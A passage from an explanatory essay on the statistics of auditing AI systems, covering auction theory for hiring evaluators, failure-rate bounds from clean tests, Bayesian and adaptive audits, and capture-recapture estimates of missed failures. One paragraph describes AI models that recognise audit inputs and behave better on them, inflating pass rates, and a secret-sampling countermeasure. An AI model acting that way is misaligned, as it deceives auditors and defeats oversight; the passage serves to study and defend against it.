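The informed seller in this example relies on rare bidders with extreme values. Babaioff and colleagues also studied distributions with a monotone hazard rate, which excludes such long tails. It means that as the price climbs, a remaining bidder becomes more likely to drop out at the next small increase. For these distributions, about 0.44n extra bidders are enough, rather than n, in large markets with as many units as bidders.

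If the items differ, the informed seller's best method can be very complicated, with bundles, discounts and lotteries. A simpler method is to auction each item separately. For n bidders and m items whose values are independent and regular, and add up for each bidder, Eden and colleagues proved that n + 2(m − 1) extra bidders are enough for separate auctions to match the informed seller's best expected revenue. *Optimal (and Benchmark-Optimal) Competition Complexity for Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (Beyhaghi and Weinberg, 2018) added two upper limits on the number needed, n(ln(1 + m/n) + 2) and 9√(nm). With 10,000 bidders and four items, the square-root formula gives 1,800 extra bidders, while the earlier one gives 10,006.

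*Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) shows that when there are more bidders than items, and at least two items, the square-root bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of items therefore roughly doubles the number of extra bidders needed in the worst case. When items greatly outnumber bidders, that number grows like n log(m/n), where n is the number of original bidders and m is the number of items.

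These numbers depend on both the distribution and which plain auction the seller uses. Beyhaghi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions*, proved that under a somewhat stronger form of regularity, the number of extra bidders needed no longer depends on the number of items. In their example with one original bidder, selling the items separately requires more and more extra bidders as the number of items grows, while selling them all as one bundle requires only one extra bidder.

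Eden and colleagues note that if a bidder's values for two items can depend on each other, then for some distributions separate auctions with any finite number of bidders earn less than an informed seller earns from one bidder.

### Correlated bidders

Correlation between bidders has two different effects. Bulow and Klemperer considered affiliated signals, which roughly means that a bidder with good news about the item's value should expect others to have good news too. Affiliation tends to raise the seller's revenue in a plain auction. When two bidders' values are closer together, the losing bid is closer to the winner's value, so the winner keeps less profit. In the uniform example with two bidders, the winner pays 1/3 on average if their values are independent. If their values are always identical, they bid each other up to the full value, and the winner pays 1/2 on average.

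But an informed seller who can use any selling method can generally exploit correlation in the bidders' information to take their entire profit. Bulow and Klemperer cite 1985 work by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, among others, for this result.

In a small example, two bidders each value an item at $10 or $20 with equal probability, and their values match 80% of the time. A plain auction sells the item for $20 when both values are high, which happens 40% of the time, and for $10 otherwise, so it earns $14 on average. The higher of the two values averages $16. The $2 difference comes from the 20% of cases in which a high-value bidder faces a low-value rival and makes a $10 profit.

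The informed seller can get it back with a side bet. Each bidder pays $2.67 if the rival reports a high value and receives $0.67 if the rival reports a low one. A low-value bidder usually faces a low-value rival, so this bidder breaks even on average. A high-value bidder usually faces a high-value rival, so this bidder loses $2 on average, which is exactly the profit they expect from the auction. Nobody can gain by lying, because the bet depends only on the rival's report. The seller now earns the full $16.

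Suppose a third bidder joins and swapping high and low values still leaves the probabilities unchanged. At least two of the three bidders then have the high value half the time. A plain auction with three bidders earns $15 on average, which is less than the informed seller gets from two, so the extra bidder no longer makes up for not knowing the distribution.

The side bet requires exact knowledge of the correlation, and someone who loses the auction may still owe $2.67. With affiliated signals, Bulow and Klemperer's result still holds if the seller is limited to methods in which losers pay nothing, only the bidder with the most favourable signal can win, and that bidder's payment never falls as the signal improves. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the idea behind the bet to AI, using scores based on what AI agents report about one another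 to make honest reports worthwhile. The paper concerns incentives, not how many evaluators an auditor needs.

### Buying an audit

The theorem can apply directly to the price of an audit. In a footnote, Bulow and Klemperer mention purchasing, where competition among suppliers lowers the average price instead of raising it.

Suppose a red-team test is worth $100,000 to an auditor, and an evaluator's cost of running it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. An auditor who knows this and has one candidate should offer $50,000. The evaluator accepts half the time, so the auditor gains $25,000 on average. An auditor who doesn't know the distribution of costs can ask two evaluators to bid, hire the lower bidder and pay the higher bid. The test then always takes place, at an average price of $66,667, so the auditor gains $33,333 on average. These gains are the 1/4 and 1/3 from the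 uniform example, multiplied by $100,000.

The assumptions are plausible for routine work that many firms can do at similar cost. They fit badly when one laboratory already has the necessary tools and could do the test for $10,000, while every other firm would need about $95,000. Competitive bidding then sets a price near $95,000, and adding another firm with similar costs to the others barely lowers it. An auditor who knew the laboratory's costs could offer it slightly more than $10,000.

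The calculation also assumes that every evaluator's test is equally valuable. It helps the auditor get a good price for a fixed service, but it doesn't show whether the cheapest evaluator finds as many failures as the others, or would search as hard after winning on price.

### Why the theorem does not extend to finding failures

A seller uses the distribution of bidders' values to set a reserve price, whereas an auditor uses the distribution of failures to decide where to look. Competition can replace a reserve price because bidders know their own values and reveal them by bidding. But an additional evaluator, like the existing ones, doesn't know which cell contains the failure.

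This difference breaks the proof at its second step. For that step to carry over, uninformed search would have to be the best use of n + 1 evaluators, just as a plain auction is the best way of always selling to n + 1 bidders. But sending the evaluators to the cells most likely to contain a failure is better whenever some cells are likelier than others. The third step carries over easily, because an informed auditor can add an evaluator who does nothing and find exactly as much as before.

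In a search, one additional evaluator makes up for missing knowledge only if the probability is spread almost evenly across the cells, in which case knowledge helps little anyway. In the 1,000-cell model, two uninformed evaluators who divide the cells test 100 of them and succeed 10% of the time. They match one informed auditor only if the 50 likeliest cells hold at most 10% of the probability, which is twice the average for 50 cells. Eleven uninformed evaluators match ten informed ones only if the 500 likeliest cells hold at most 55%. The auction theorem applies more widely, since one extra bidder is enough for any regular distribution of values, and regular distributions come in many shapes.

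Correlation also affects evaluators differently from bidders. Two evaluators who always miss the same failures find no more than one of them would, whereas two bidders with identical values give the seller the best possible price. An auditor who reasoned from auctions might therefore see similarity between evaluators as harmless or even useful.

Even within economics, researchers have to prove the trade again when the objective changes. Mu'alem (2026), in *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling*, studied a simple rule that gives each job to whichever machine reports the shortest processing time for it. The aim is for the busiest machine to finish as early as possible. To come within a fraction ε of the best possible schedule on m machines, the rule needs, in the worst case, a number of copies of each machine proportional to m/ε. That many are enough if jobs rarely end up on the same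 copy. One additional machine is not enough, even though the rule resembles a plain auction in which machines compete for jobs.

Nobody appears to have published such a theorem for AI audits or red teaming, so "one more evaluator" remains an analogy when the aim is to find failures. The closest formal work, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), bounds a different quantity, namely how far a single result can change an auditor's belief under a fixed testing budget. The bound depends on how well the tests distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, and it covers both adaptive red teaming and fixed benchmarks.

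## What a clean audit proves when failure rates are unknown

Suppose an auditor runs n tests, each an independent draw from real use, and the audit is clean, meaning the system passes all of them. If the system fails at rate r per use, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.01% after 30,000. For AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, Kaur puts the upper limit after a clean run at 0.57%.

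An auditor who knows nothing about the failures can use this bound, because it applies to the combined rate of all failures, wherever they occur. If five evaluators each run n clean tests, the bound falls to 3/(5n). The extra evaluators help here only by adding tests, so one evaluator who ran 5n clean tests would get the same bound.

The bound assumes that whoever judges the tests recognises every failure, and that each input is as likely in testing as in operation. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) states both premises for a similar case, in which 4,602 clean tests give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. An auditor who knows what share of failures the judge misses can easily adjust the bound. If the judge notices only half of them, for example, the bound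 doubles to 6/n. A mismatch between the inputs in testing and those in operation can cause a much larger error.

### When the tests differ from real use

Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests, all in English, but a fifth of its users write in Spanish. The failure rate in English is then at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The tests give no upper limit for Spanish, so the overall rate could be just over 20%. If the system also passes a second evaluator's tests in English, the 0.03% limit would fall, but the overall rate could still be about 20%.

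Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' prompts.

An auditor who knows roughly how far the two mixes differ can limit the error in the overall failure rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves that this error is at most the share of use assigned to the wrong contexts, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates of any context. If 10% of use is assigned to the wrong contexts and the rates range from 0% to 2%, the error is at most 0.2 percentage points. But an auditor who doesn't know the failure rates won't know this gap either, and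 may have to assume that it is close to 100 percentage points.

A low bound on the failure rate across all users also doesn't rule out a high failure rate for a small group. If the group makes up 1% of use, 300 random tests will include about three from it. To get 300 from the group, the auditor needs about 30,000 random tests or a way to sample the group's questions directly.

Some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Suppose a system fails in 1% of real uses but recognises 90% of the audit's inputs and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the audit is then 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, compared with 5% if it recognised none of the inputs. deVadoss suggests drawing the audit secretly from real traffic. The auditor chooses at random which interactions to judge, seals the list cryptographically before they happen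 and opens it afterwards, so the system cannot detect which interactions will be judged. This method requires judges who can assess real interactions after the fact, and deVadoss has tried it only on synthetic data.

Even tests from the right mix may contain less information than you would expect from their number. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the others. Kaur calculates that a set with 25 prompts per template, and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, contains about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The same reduction applies when several evaluators share a set of templates.

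### Testing and repairing

Auditors often want to know how reliable a system will be after its developer fixes the problems they find. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit that holds whatever the individual failure rates are and requires only the number of faults, the defects that cause the failure modes.

A fault that causes failures at rate r escapes t random tests with probability e^(−rt). If it escapes, it goes on causing failures at rate r, and if it doesn't, the developer removes it. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is therefore

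r × e^(−rt)

This is small for common faults, which rarely survive, and for very rare ones, which hardly ever matter. It is largest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. After 10,000 tests, the contributions look like this:

| Failure rate of the fault | Chance of surviving 10,000 tests | Expected contribution afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.0000368 |
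| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.0000090 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 0.0000010 |

No fault can contribute more than 1/(et), so N faults leave an expected failure rate of at most

N/(et)

With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, this is 0.00037 per use. Five evaluators with 10,000 tests each reduce it to 0.000074. Here too, the extra evaluators count only as more tests. In the baseline formula, each evaluator misses a given fault with probability q = e^(−rt), and all five miss it with probability q^5 = e^(−5rt), the same as for one evaluator running 5t tests.

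The bound is an average over all possible test results, so an auditor shouldn't apply it to one clean result. Suppose each of the ten faults has a rate of 1 in 10,000, so that the system initially fails once in 1,000 uses. On average, 10,000 tests expose about six of the ten, and the remaining failure rate is 0.00037. If the tests happen to expose none, which has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, all ten faults remain and the rate is still 0.001. The bound is useful for deciding how much testing to do, but 3/n is a safer guide after a clean audit.

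#### What the repairs must achieve

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the developer removes each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that removing it doesn't change the failure rates of the others, and that the mix of inputs stays the same. They also consider what happens when these assumptions fail. The bound doubles in a simplified model of poor diagnosis, where each fault has to cause two failures before anyone identifies it. A repair that introduces a new fault matters less in the long run, because all the later tests can expose the new fault. But when users start using the system in a new way, earlier tests provide no evidence about that use.

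These assumptions suit a conventional program better than a large language model. A programmer can correct one line of a program and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model to stop one kind of failure may change its behaviour on many unrelated inputs, or may only teach it to refuse the evaluator's exact wording. If other wordings still trigger the failure, the developer has not removed it, and the formula gives too low a figure.

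The evidence for the bound comes from conventional software. In one test, Bishop and Bloomfield checked it against an experiment on three versions of a program, which contained 31 distinct faults between them. As testing went on, most of the observed times to the next failure were longer than the calculated worst case. They knew the number of faults only because the experiment was over, whereas an auditor would have to estimate it, for instance from how much evaluators' findings overlap.

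The worst case requires all the faults to have the same failure rate, 1/t, which is unlikely. If their rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. Earlier work had found that fault rates tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield later used this finding to derive a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

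### Why rare failures make further discoveries expensive

An even spread of failure rates also explains why a growing panel finds fewer new failures per evaluator. Suppose a system has five faults with rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, five between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on for many more steps. Running t tests exposes most faults with rates well above 1/t and few with rates well below it. Running ten times as many tests therefore exposes about five more faults, whatever the starting number of tests.

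If one evaluator runs 10,000 tests, it takes nine more evaluators with the same workload to find the next five faults, and another 90 to find the five after that. Each additional fault raises the total number of tests needed by about 58%, so the total grows exponentially with the number of faults found. Ten evaluators working in parallel can still find the same faults ten times as fast as one.

The overall failure rate falls much more steadily. With this spread of faults, and with each fault repaired when it is found, the rate is about 0.00022 after 10,000 tests and 0.000022 after 100,000, so ten times as many evaluators reduce it by a factor of ten. The faults found later are rarer, but there are enough of them that repairing them sustains this reduction.

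Whether the additional evaluators are worth the money then depends on how harmful the failures are. If all failures are about equally harmful, the falling overall rate is a fair measure of what the evaluators achieve. If the rare failures include something like the pharmacy's drug fault, the auditor needs that particular fault to be found, and a low overall rate gives little assurance that it has been.

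Bishop and Bloomfield also mention an extreme case, with infinitely many faults that are each infinitely rare. Testing and repair then never lower the failure rate, because each repair removes a negligible share of it. A language model with a separate weakness for each of a million odd phrasings would come close to this. Putting N = 1,000,000 and t = 10,000 into the formula gives an upper limit of 37 failures per use, which is uninformative because a system can fail at most once per use.

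### Conclusions from a partial prior

An auditor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below a given level. The 95% in the 3/n bound instead means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have passed all n tests at most 5% of the time.

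Few auditors can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the part they can justify and derive the worst conclusion compatible with it.

#### A chance that there is no fault

In the simplest case, which comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the auditor states only the probability P that the system has no fault of the relevant kind. The system then passes n tests. If its failure rate in the faulty case is r, the chance that it also survives the next m uses without a failure is

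(P + (1 − P)(1 − r)^(n + m)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − r)^n)

The auditor doesn't know r, so they use the value that makes this chance smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no more complicated distribution of failure rates could make it smaller.

With P = 0.5, 10,000 clean tests and 10,000 future uses, the worst value of r is about 1 in 11,300. A system with that failure rate passes all 10,000 tests 41% of the time, so a clean audit raises the probability of no fault from 50% to about 71%. The chance of no failure in the next 10,000 uses is then 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41, or about 83%. If the auditor is right about the 50%, the chance is at least this high whatever the true failure rate is.

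With five evaluators and 50,000 clean tests, the guaranteed chance rises to 95%. If the prior probability that the system has no fault is 90% instead of 50%, the guaranteed chance is 97% with only one evaluator. So in this example, good grounds for believing that a system has no fault raise the guaranteed chance slightly more than four additional evaluators do.

Choosing a high failure rate for the faulty case makes the conclusion less cautious. If the auditor assumes that a faulty system would fail once in 100 uses, 10,000 clean tests practically rule out a fault, and the calculated chance of no failure is almost 100%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can produce an optimistic conclusion in this way.

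Attackers have broken every leading large language model in public competitions, so it is hard to justify a substantial probability that such a model is free of failures. The method is better suited to a simple component that blocks harmful actions by the model, such as a short program that stops an AI agent from making payments above a fixed amount. Experts can inspect such a program thoroughly, and similar programs may have worked for years.

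#### A belief about the failure rate

The partial prior can also be a belief that the failure rate is low, rather than zero. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied this case for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose an auditor is 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 80% and just above 1 in 10,000 with probability 20%. Each clean test is only slight evidence for the lower rate, so the auditor needs about 17,300 of them to reach 95%.

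An auditor who was only 10% sure at the start would need about 57,100 tests. If each evaluator runs 10,000 tests, the auditor who was 80% sure needs two evaluators and the one who was 10% sure needs six. The initial confidence needs evidence behind it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, verified safety subsystems and the record of similar products. Without such evidence, the decision to use four fewer evaluators rests on a guess.

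Filling in the missing parts of a prior with a convenient assumption can also mean that many tests are needed. One common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an assessor with this prior needs 4,602 clean tests to be about 99% sure that the next 46 uses will be free of failures.

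Salako and Muhammad then kept only three probabilities from the uniform prior, those of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The number of clean tests needed rose to 46,861. If each evaluator runs 4,602 tests, the assessor needs eleven evaluators instead of one, just because the assessor no longer assumes how the probability is distributed within each range.

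A failure during testing can lower confidence far more than a clean run raises it. In this example, a single failure raises the required total from 46,861 to 52,320. In Strigini and Povyakalo's simplest case, where the auditor assumes nothing about the failure rate of a faulty system, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, because it proves the system has a fault and the prior doesn't rule out a fault that causes failure almost every time.

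These calculations again treat the tests as independent. Salako and Muhammad note that even slight dependence between tests can change conservative results considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Often an auditor has to decide between two descriptions of a system, such as whether a new model is as unsafe as the old one or has half its failure rate. A clean result is evidence for the safer description only so far as it is less likely under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

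((1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − safe rate))^n

The auditor multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

If an unsafe system fails 1% of tests and a safe one fails 0.5%, the unsafe system is 0.07 times as likely as the safe one to pass all 520 tests. An auditor who thought a system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would, after a clean result, lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 7%. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 43%.

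For any number of tests, there is a failure rate below which a clean result can't shift the odds that a system is unsafe by a chosen factor. Kaur calculated that 100,000 clean tests can halve those odds only if an unsafe system fails at least about 0.000014 of the time, or 1 in 72,000 tests. This assumes that a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one, the tests are independent and the rule for scoring an answer as harmful is fixed. Five evaluators with 100,000 tests each would lower this minimum to a fifth, about 0.0000028. A stricter scoring rule could also raise the measured failure rate above the minimum, because it would count borderline answers, which occur more often.

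The required shift in the odds depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two descriptions are equally likely at first, a clean audit must reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. Kaur finds that this takes 915 tests for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 items.

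Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful answer. With 520 tests, a clean result is the stronger evidence only if an unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate above about 1 in 750. At a rate of 1%, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful answers, so even one is fewer than expected and favours the safer description. At 0.01%, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe.

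#### Evaluators who can tell the difference

The evaluators in these calculations submit prompts without knowing which ones would expose an unsafe model. A skilled red team can do much better. Kaur gives an example of a campaign that succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. With a fixed set of prompts that an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one fails 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much.

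Three such campaigns would reduce the odds by a factor of 729, provided that each is a fresh attempt and its errors are independent of the others'. An auditor who also counted their hundreds of individual prompts as independent tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because a red team chooses each prompt based on the last.

An evaluator whose attacks often succeed is not necessarily valuable. If its campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns like this provide less evidence of safety than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team, so the auditor would do better to replace this evaluator than to hire four more like it.

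To use these numbers, an auditor has to know how often a red team succeeds against dangerous models and against safe ones. Kaur recommends testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. A model that everyone agrees is safe is even harder to find. The 90% and 10% are illustrations, not measurements of any real team.

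Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur acknowledges that its derivations are elementary. They rely on a bound for results without failures that dates from 1983. The arithmetic is easy to check and holds under the stated conditions. It is less certain whether real failure rates are near the values in the examples, because developers have published few estimates.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

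Auditors rarely choose all their tests in advance. They look at the first results, follow up anything odd and stop when they have seen enough, often after only 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. An auditor who checks for significance after every case, and is willing to continue indefinitely, will eventually get a significant result even if the system has no problem.

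*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests whose error rate stays under control no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor examines a claim that the system meets a required score in every subgroup of inputs that makes up at least, say, 5% of use. Before each test, the auditor picks a subgroup that looks weak and bets against the system.

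Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor, starting with $1, bets that the chosen subgroup has an accuracy of only 60%. A correct answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.60/0.83, or about 0.72, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.17, or about 2.35. If the true accuracy is 83%, the auditor breaks even on average, and if it is higher, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the subgroups and whenever the betting stops. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim that the system meets the required accuracy. If the subgroup's accuracy really is 60%, reaching $20 takes about 20 tests.

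In experiments with simulated weaknesses in answers to science questions, an auditor who knew which subgroup was weak needed only about 15 to 25 tests. Zhou and colleagues also built an automatic auditor that had to learn where the weaknesses were. They tried it on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automatic auditor wasn't told the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones and found the problem faster than methods that fixed their sampling in advance.

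#### Why a pass takes longer than a failure

A system can fail such an audit early, but it can't pass early. Passing requires rejecting a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a weak subgroup within a set budget of tests. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid method can do better than chance at rejecting this claim before the budget is spent, because the auditor might still find the weakness on the last few tests. Evidence for a pass therefore starts to accumulate only when the budget runs out.

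Even then, a pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak subgroup. In the experiments, auditors who divided their samples equally among all known subgroups often passed systems that had a serious weakness. The statistics were correct, since the systems had survived those particular audits, but a reader could easily have mistaken the result for proof that the systems were safe.

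Several evaluators can take turns betting from the same account, since the guarantee holds for any bets that depend only on earlier results. Unlike in the 3/n bound, the choice of evaluators matters. An evaluator who suspects the weak subgroup makes the money grow quickly, and one who bets on subgroups where the system works well loses it. If nobody on the panel would think of the weak subgroup, a larger budget only makes the eventual pass look more convincing.

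The method also provides little information about rare failures. The drug fault affects one in 10,000 of the pharmacy's questions. Even if all the affected questions fell in a subgroup making up 5% of use, the fault would spoil only 0.2% of that subgroup's answers, so the chatbot could legitimately pass a demanding audit.

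## Estimating missed failures from the overlap of findings

When an audit finds nothing, five evaluators provide the same evidence as one who runs five times as many tests. If they find failures, separate evaluators have an advantage because an auditor can compare their lists. If two evaluators who worked independently report mostly the same failures, probably few failures of the kind they can find remain. If their lists barely overlap, each missed most of what the other found, and there are probably many more that neither found.

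### The two-evaluator estimate

Suppose evaluator A finds 30 distinct failures, evaluator B finds 24, and 12 of these are on both lists. Together they have found 42. To estimate how many they missed, the auditor can use B's list as a test of A. A found 12 of B's 24 failures, or half. If B's list is a fair sample of all the failures, A found half of them all, and since A found 30, the total is 60. The two evaluators therefore missed 18. In general, if A finds a failures, B finds b and they have m in common, the estimated total is

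N = (a × b) / m

The overlap also gives an estimate of each evaluator's miss probability, which the baseline formula requires and auditors rarely know. A misses half of the failures and B misses 60%, so together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the 60, which is again 18.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, and later count how many in a second catch are marked. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 for fish migrating into the Limfjord, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl. Software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document, according to the review *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues).

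Two short lists of findings give only a rough estimate, even under ideal conditions. If a system has 60 failures, all equally easy to find, and A and B independently find 30 and 24 of them, the overlap will typically differ from the expected 12 by about two. An overlap of 14 gives an estimate of 11 missed failures, and an overlap of 10 gives 28.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The estimate assumes that the evaluators find failures independently, that all failures are equally easy to find, and that the auditor can tell when two reports describe the same failure. Both evaluators must also test the same version of the system, but they can differ in skill, as A and B do.

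Dependence between evaluators can make the estimated number of missed failures fall when it should rise. Suppose A and B work from the same published list of attacks, and their overlap grows from 12 to 18 although each still finds as many failures as before. The estimated total drops from 60 to 40, and the estimated number missed drops from 18 to 4. But the pair has actually found only 36 of the 60 failures and missed 24.

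Unequal difficulty has a similar effect even if the evaluators never influence each other. Suppose 30 of the 60 failures are easy and 30 are hard, and each evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each evaluator finds 27 failures, and 19.5 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 37, with 3 missed, but the pair has actually missed 25 or 26. The estimate is too low because nearly all the shared findings are easy failures, which make the evaluators look thorough, while the hard failures barely affect the counts.

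In the extreme case, neither evaluator can find certain failures. If the system in the original example has 40 such failures in addition to the 60, A still finds 30, B still finds 24, and 12 still appear on both lists. The formula still gives 60, but the true total is 100, and the pair has missed 58 failures instead of 18. No calculation that uses only the two lists can reveal these 40, because the lists would be the same without them. A third evaluator who also can't find them would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 100.

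The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in security and B in medical advice, their lists may have nothing in common even if each has found nearly everything in their own field. The formula then divides by zero. Evaluators can avoid duplicating tests by dividing the possible inputs among themselves, but the auditor needs some of their work to overlap to estimate what they missed.

Mistakes in matching reports can raise or lower the estimate. If A and B describe 4 of their 12 common failures so differently that the auditor counts them as separate, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimated number missed rises from 18 to 44. If the auditor instead wrongly merges four pairs of different failures, the overlap rises to 16 and the estimate falls to 7. False reports usually raise the estimate, since other evaluators are unlikely to repeat them.

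It is often unclear whether two harmful answers from an AI system have the same cause. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

#### Results from software inspection

In tests on software documents, these problems mostly led to estimates that were too low. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found that several estimators tended to underestimate the number of defects in requirements documents, and that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates, which they attributed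 to unmet assumptions and tried to correct with a factor based on experience.

Briand and colleagues recommend a model in which some defects are harder to find than others, combined with a "jackknife" estimator, which corrects the estimated total based on how it changes when an inspector is left out. Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed made the same recommendation. Estimates aren't always too low. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used naturally occurring defects in students' requirements documents, they were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

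### How often users will meet an unseen failure

The unseen share is the chance that the next use will reveal a failure mode nobody has seen yet. It is a better guide for a release decision than the number of remaining failures, which doesn't show how often those failures will affect users.

The Good-Turing estimate of this share comes from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 interactions drawn at random from real use and find failures in 50 of them. The failures belong to 12 modes, of which 6 appeared exactly once and 3 exactly twice. The estimated chance that the next interaction shows a new mode is the number of modes seen once divided by the number of interactions:

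6 / 1,000 = 0.6%

We can see why by setting aside each of the 1,000 interactions in turn and checking whether any failure mode it shows also appears in the other 999. Exactly 6 interactions show a failure mode that appears in none of the others. The next interaction should therefore have about a 6 in 1,000 chance of showing a new failure mode.

Dividing the 6 modes by the 50 failures gives a 12% chance that the next failure is of a new kind. The chance that the next user encounters a new kind of failure requires a different denominator.

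The estimate requires no assumption about how many failure modes there are or how common each one is. It is slightly too high on average, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), but a single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true share averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true share in 47% of samples.

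#### A limit for AI agents

Li and colleagues developed a limit that is also reliable in individual cases. After each session with an AI agent, their method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new failure mode. The chance that the true value ever exceeds this limit is at most 5%, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough. Like Zhou and colleagues' adaptive audits, the method treats testing as a series of bets.

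In a trial, Li and colleagues repeatedly sampled from 4,961 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. They also tried an automatic judge and checked only some of its verdicts. One version of this method required checking only 896 verdicts but sampling 8,943 sessions.

The guarantee requires the sessions to come from the deployment distribution, or to differ from it in a way the developer knows exactly. It also requires every true failure to have some chance of being checked reliably. Otherwise the automatic judge could miss one kind of failure every time, and the limit would not cover it. The trial counted sessions that an AI judge had originally scored at 70 or more as free of failures without rechecking them, so the method could not detect any failures in those sessions.

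### Chao's lower bound and fuzz testing

The modes that appeared once or twice can also provide a minimum for the total number of failure modes. If f₁ modes appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, Chao's estimate of the number still unseen is

f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example with 12 known modes, Chao's 1984 formula gives 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 missed modes, for a total of 18. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing methods to machine learning, describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound.

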